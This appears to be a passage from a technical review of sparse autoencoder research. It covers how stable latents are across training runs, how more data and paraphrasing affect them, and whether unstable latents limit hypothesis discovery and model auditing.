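The unstable latents matter much less than the stable ones. Removing a set of stable latents damaged the reconstruction far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable latents were active less than half as often, and their descriptions were more likely to be about pieces of words than about phrases or ideas. Longer training reduced their number, but about 8% of the latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

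Together, the unstable latents occupy much the same region of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each run divides this region differently, much as a linear autoencoder finds the right subspace but with arbitrary axes. They reproduced the effect with 100 planted features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Nearly every run recovered the other 80, but those in the plane were recovered only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2 the region is much less compact, with an effective dimension of around 450 to 500 out of 768, and the researchers say they have not shown that their explanation accounts for every unstable latent. The dominant principal component is another known cause of instability.

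When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although descriptions of the latents could still score highly. This control is the strongest evidence that latents are not arbitrary, because it shows that stability depends on something the model learned in training. Stability can also distinguish a trained model from a random one when description scores do not.

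A latent that keeps disappearing across training runs is poor evidence of a feature, but one that keeps returning could still be a repeatable error. PCA gives the same directions every time if their variances differ, yet each direction can mix two features. Hedging and absorption lower the loss in every run, so two autoencoders may well make the same mistake. The ReLU design is the most stable in the table, and its L1 penalty is one of the known causes of absorption.

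### More data and different wording

Some of the disagreement between runs may come from training on too little data. In October 2026, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with references trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared latent. These are the shares for Gemma 2 2B:

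| Design | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 2% | 17% | 29% |
| ReLU | 28% | 41% | 47% |

Reconstruction was close to the reference at 5 million tokens and very close at 25 million. An autoencoder can therefore be nearly finished as measured by reconstruction, the usual measure, while hardly any of its latents have settled. The scores for descriptions and editing showed no steady trend with more data.

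These percentages may overstate the agreement between independent runs. Ghosh and colleagues show three examples of matched latents, and in two of them the latent has the same position in both dictionaries. That would be extremely unlikely unless the runs began from the same random weights. Paulo and Belrose mention a similar problem with the Gemma Scope autoencoders, which all started from one seed, so agreement between them may partly reflect the shared start.

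Ghosh and colleagues prove that two runs will converge on the same latents if several conditions hold. The hardest to meet is that only one dictionary minimizes the loss, ignoring the order of the latents. If two different dictionaries do equally well, more data gives no reason to prefer either. The earlier uniqueness condition doesn't guarantee a single best dictionary, because it concerns the code for a given dictionary.

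A latent that represents a meaning should also stay active when the text is paraphrased. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on GPT-2. Latents active on at least half of all inputs nearly always stayed active. Rare latents, active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, stayed active 65% of the time in TopK autoencoders with 32 active latents, and only 50% of the time with 128. Dictionary width made almost no difference.

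The TopK cutoff causes latents to switch off when text is paraphrased. If k is 2 and the three largest encoder outputs are 5, 4.1 and 4.0, a tiny change in the activation can swap the second and third, turning one latent off and another on. In one of the larger dictionaries, latents closest to the cutoff switched off in 94% of paraphrases, compared with 0.6% for those furthest from it. As k increased, reconstruction error fell over the same range in which the rare latents became less reliable, so tuning k for accuracy alone could make those latents worse. Some of the switching is legitimate, since a latent for a particular word should turn off when the word changes.

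### Discovery without unique latents

Peng and colleagues argue that much of this matters less than it seems, because the best use of sparse autoencoders doesn't require the latents to be the model's true features. They say the disappointing results come from tasks where the researcher already knows the concept and wants to detect it or steer with it, and that sparse autoencoders are more useful when the researcher doesn't know which concept to look for.

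The paper's main example is a study of news headlines. Researchers, including one of the paper's lead authors, trained a sparse autoencoder on numerical representations of headlines, selected latents that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. Each description became a hypothesis, such as that headlines about a certain topic attract more readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly or using the original representations without an autoencoder, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful.

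Once somebody has the description, they can label headlines for the concept and test the hypothesis without using the latent. The argument therefore doesn't depend on whether the latent missed half of the relevant headlines, or whether another run would have divided the topic differently.

This is convincing for headlines, provided the final test uses new data. If a researcher screens 10,000 latents at the 5% significance level, about 500 will pass by chance. It would be useful to know whether one of Korznikov and colleagues' frozen autoencoders could generate equally good hypotheses. Judging by their probing scores, it might do fairly well, in which case the benefit would come more from a large and varied list of candidates than from learning the right ones.

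The argument is weaker when the discovery is about the model itself. Peng and colleagues describe a study, using a close relative of the sparse autoencoder, in which a language model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". A latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. Nobody can label a text for whether a model is planning, so the researchers tested this by intervening on the model's internal activity, and the results supported the planning account. Such an experiment can show that a direction affects the output, but not that the model treats that direction as a single unit, because a mixture of several features would also have an effect.

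Checking afterwards also catches only false discoveries, not missed features. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that a full list of a model's features might one day let people verify that the model will never lie. But an auditor who searches one dictionary for a latent related to deception and finds none has learned little, because a dictionary from another run might contain one. Pooling several runs would help, but even after nine runs, each dictionary still had many latents that none of the others had. Training for reconstruction also gives the least weight to rare features, which may be the ones an auditor cares about most.
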